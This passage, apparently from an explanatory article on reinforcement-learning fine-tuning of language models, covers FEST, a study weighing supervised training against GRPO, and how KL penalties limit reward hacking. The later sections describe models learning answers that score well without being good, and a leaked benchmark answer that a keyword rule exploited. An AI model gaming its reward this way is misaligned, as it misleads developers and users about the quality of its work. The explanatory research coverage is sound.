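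FEST also varies β according to whether the model's answer was wrong and whether every answer in its group was wrong. Developers can therefore make imitation strong where the model always fails and mild where it already succeeds. Nair and colleagues' filter for robots served the same purpose but relied on a critic's estimate, while in FEST the answer can be checked directly. Yan and colleagues report that, on mathematics tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, FEST beat other methods given the same 128 demonstrations and matched some that used tens of thousands.

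### When supervised training leaves little to reinforce

Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured what each stage contributes. Their benchmark has 1,877 artificial tasks in which a model reads settings and logs from a failed training job, identifies the fault and corrects the settings. A program gives partial credit for each correct part. The model had 3 billion parameters and trained on 1,200 worked answers, which were always right because they came from the task generator.

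In a pilot on the hard tasks, the base model scored 0.311. After 15 steps of GRPO it scored 0.314, and after one pass through the worked answers it scored 0.785. Sagtani and Garg then lengthened both kinds of training and tested them in combination, including on tasks with unfamiliar wording and variations.

| Training | Hard tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| 60 steps of GRPO | 0.325 | 0.370 |
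| Worked answers | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| Worked answers, then 60 steps of GRPO | 0.830 | 0.858 |

On the hard task types chosen in advance for the main comparison, GRPO added 0.22 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51). On the corresponding unfamiliar tasks, it added 0.33 points (0.02 to 0.68). After supervised training, the model was 17 points short of a perfect score on the hard tasks, and GRPO closed about 1% of that gap.

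Sagtani and Garg suggest that the model reached this limit because its remaining errors were too consistent. The demonstrator can't have set the limit, since its answers were perfect, and they didn't use a KL penalty. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks where the model fell short of full marks, its three test answers all received the same score. GRPO gets no gradient from a group of answers with the same score, whether they are all wrong or all equally close to right. Supervised training had raised the model's score but removed much of the variation that GRPO needed.

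This explanation is still a hypothesis, since they measured the agreement between answers after training but didn't vary it experimentally. The reinforcement learning was also brief. It ran for 60 steps, each with 16 questions and eight answers per question, for a total of 7,680 answers, whereas R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million. The result is good evidence that worked answers can be much more efficient when they are correct and plentiful, but it provides little evidence about what long training could add to a large model.

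### Anchors when rewards are flawed

If a checker rewards exactly what developers want, the main effect of holding the model near a reference, once training is stable, is to lower performance. But many tasks have no such checker. For helpfulness, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers. A reward model is a neural network that predicts which of two answers a judge would prefer. A language model trained against it may learn to produce answers that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking.

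Suppose good answers score 0.7 and a trick that is worthless to the user scores 1. The reference model uses the trick once in 1,000 answers. Without a penalty, the policy with the highest expected reward always uses the trick. A KL penalty changes the optimum as follows.

| β | Share of answers that use the trick |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% |
| 0.05 | 29% |
| 0.02 | More than 99.9% |

A strong enough anchor keeps the trick rare, even though the developer doesn't know it exists. But it would suppress the answer just as much if the answer were a real discovery worth 1 to the user. The effect of a KL penalty depends only on how unusual an answer is and how well it scores, so a penalty that protects against unknown tricks also suppresses unknown improvements.

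Resetting the reference weakens this protection. Five complete stages at β = 0.1 have the same optimum as one stage at β = 0.02, where the trick dominates the model's outputs. A moving reference is therefore suitable only when developers trust the reward.

Developers can also limit the damage by stopping early. DeepSeek's researchers found that longer training against their preference-based reward could lead to reward hacking, so they used that reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in R1's final stage. They avoided learned reward models when training R1-Zero to reason.

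Checkable rewards can have flaws too. In an early version of Sagtani and Garg's benchmark, information attached to each question gave away the answer, so a simple keyword rule earned a perfect score. After they fixed the leak, it scored 0.296. NVIDIA's model began repeating its answers without stopping, despite the KL penalty. The researchers fixed this by penalizing answers that didn't end properly. DeepSeek checked its programming tests against known correct and incorrect solutions before using them as rewards.

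Correcting a reward in this way removes a particular flaw without penalising every unusual answer, but it works only for flaws that someone has noticed and can describe to a program. DeepSeek had no reliable reward signal for tasks such as writing, so it relied on supervised examples and ran only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.
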